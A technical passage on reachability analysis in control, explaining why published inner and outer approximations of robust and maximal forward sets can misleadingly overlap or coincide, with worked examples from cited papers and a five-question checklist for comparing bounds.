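### Bounds that overlap or coincide by accident

Exact robust forward sets lie inside exact maximal ones, but Goubault and Putot warn in their 2019 paper that a robust outer approximation may extend beyond a maximal inner one. They plot such a case for the car with two uncertain gains. Both gains now vary with time, at a rate of at most 2 in either direction, and the set must be robust to K_d. Their inner approximations allow K_p to change only between time steps, whereas their outer approximations account for all its variations. The two bounds do not show whether a state in the robust outer approximation but outside the maximal inner one is unreachable, or is reachable but missing from the inner approximation.

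A gap of zero can also be misleading. For the product wu, Goubault and Putot obtain [4, 12] both as the robust outer approximation and as the maximal inner one. Equal inner and outer bounds on the same set would be exact, but these bound different sets. The exact robust set is [5, 9], and the exact maximal set is [3, 15]. The outer approximation is therefore too large by 1 at the lower end and 3 at the upper end, and the inner one is too small by the same amounts.

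When both bounds concern the same set, Goubault and Putot treat a growing distance between them as a sign of lost precision, and suggest shorter time steps or higher-order Taylor models. If such refinement closes the gap, the computation caused it. Otherwise, the definitions behind the two bounds may differ, or the algorithm may be unable to tighten them further.

Liu and Ozay give an example of an algorithm that gets stuck. The state has two coordinates, with x₁⁺ = x₂ and x₂⁺ = u, and must stay on the segment where x₁ = x₂ and both lie in [−1, 1]. The whole segment is invariant, because the control u = x₂ leaves the state where it is. An algorithm that starts from the origin and repeatedly adds the states that can reach the current set in one step adds nothing, because no other state on the segment can reach the origin in one step. The gap between the origin and the whole segment is true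 conservatism, and more iterations do not reduce it.

### A checklist for published bounds

Before subtracting one published bound from another, a reader should check that both give the same answers to five questions:

- Which variables does the formula quantify? An initial state, arrival time or forecast under ∃ can add states. The inputs may also be numbers instead of functions of time, as they are for Goubault and Putot.
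- In which order do the variables appear? The labels "AE" and "EA" don't settle this, because the letters refer to different players in different papers.
- What does each side observe before it chooses? In the order ∀x₀∃u∀w∃s, for example, the control can respond to the initial state but not to the disturbance.
- Does the bound apply to a fixed time or to an interval? As in the train example, fixed-time sets can miss part of a tube however finely time is divided.
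- Does each side choose a whole trajectory, or respond step by step? The printed definition may not match the computation. Trodden and colleagues define their k-step set with ∀w∃u over whole sequences, which gives the controller foresight, but their recursion applies ∃u∀w at each step. For x⁺ = x + u + w, with x in [−1, 1], u in [−2, 2] and w in [−1.5, 1.5], the printed definition gives [−1, 1] for every k, while the recursion gives the empty set after one step. Their stated assumption that the controller knows the state but not the disturbance supports the recursion.
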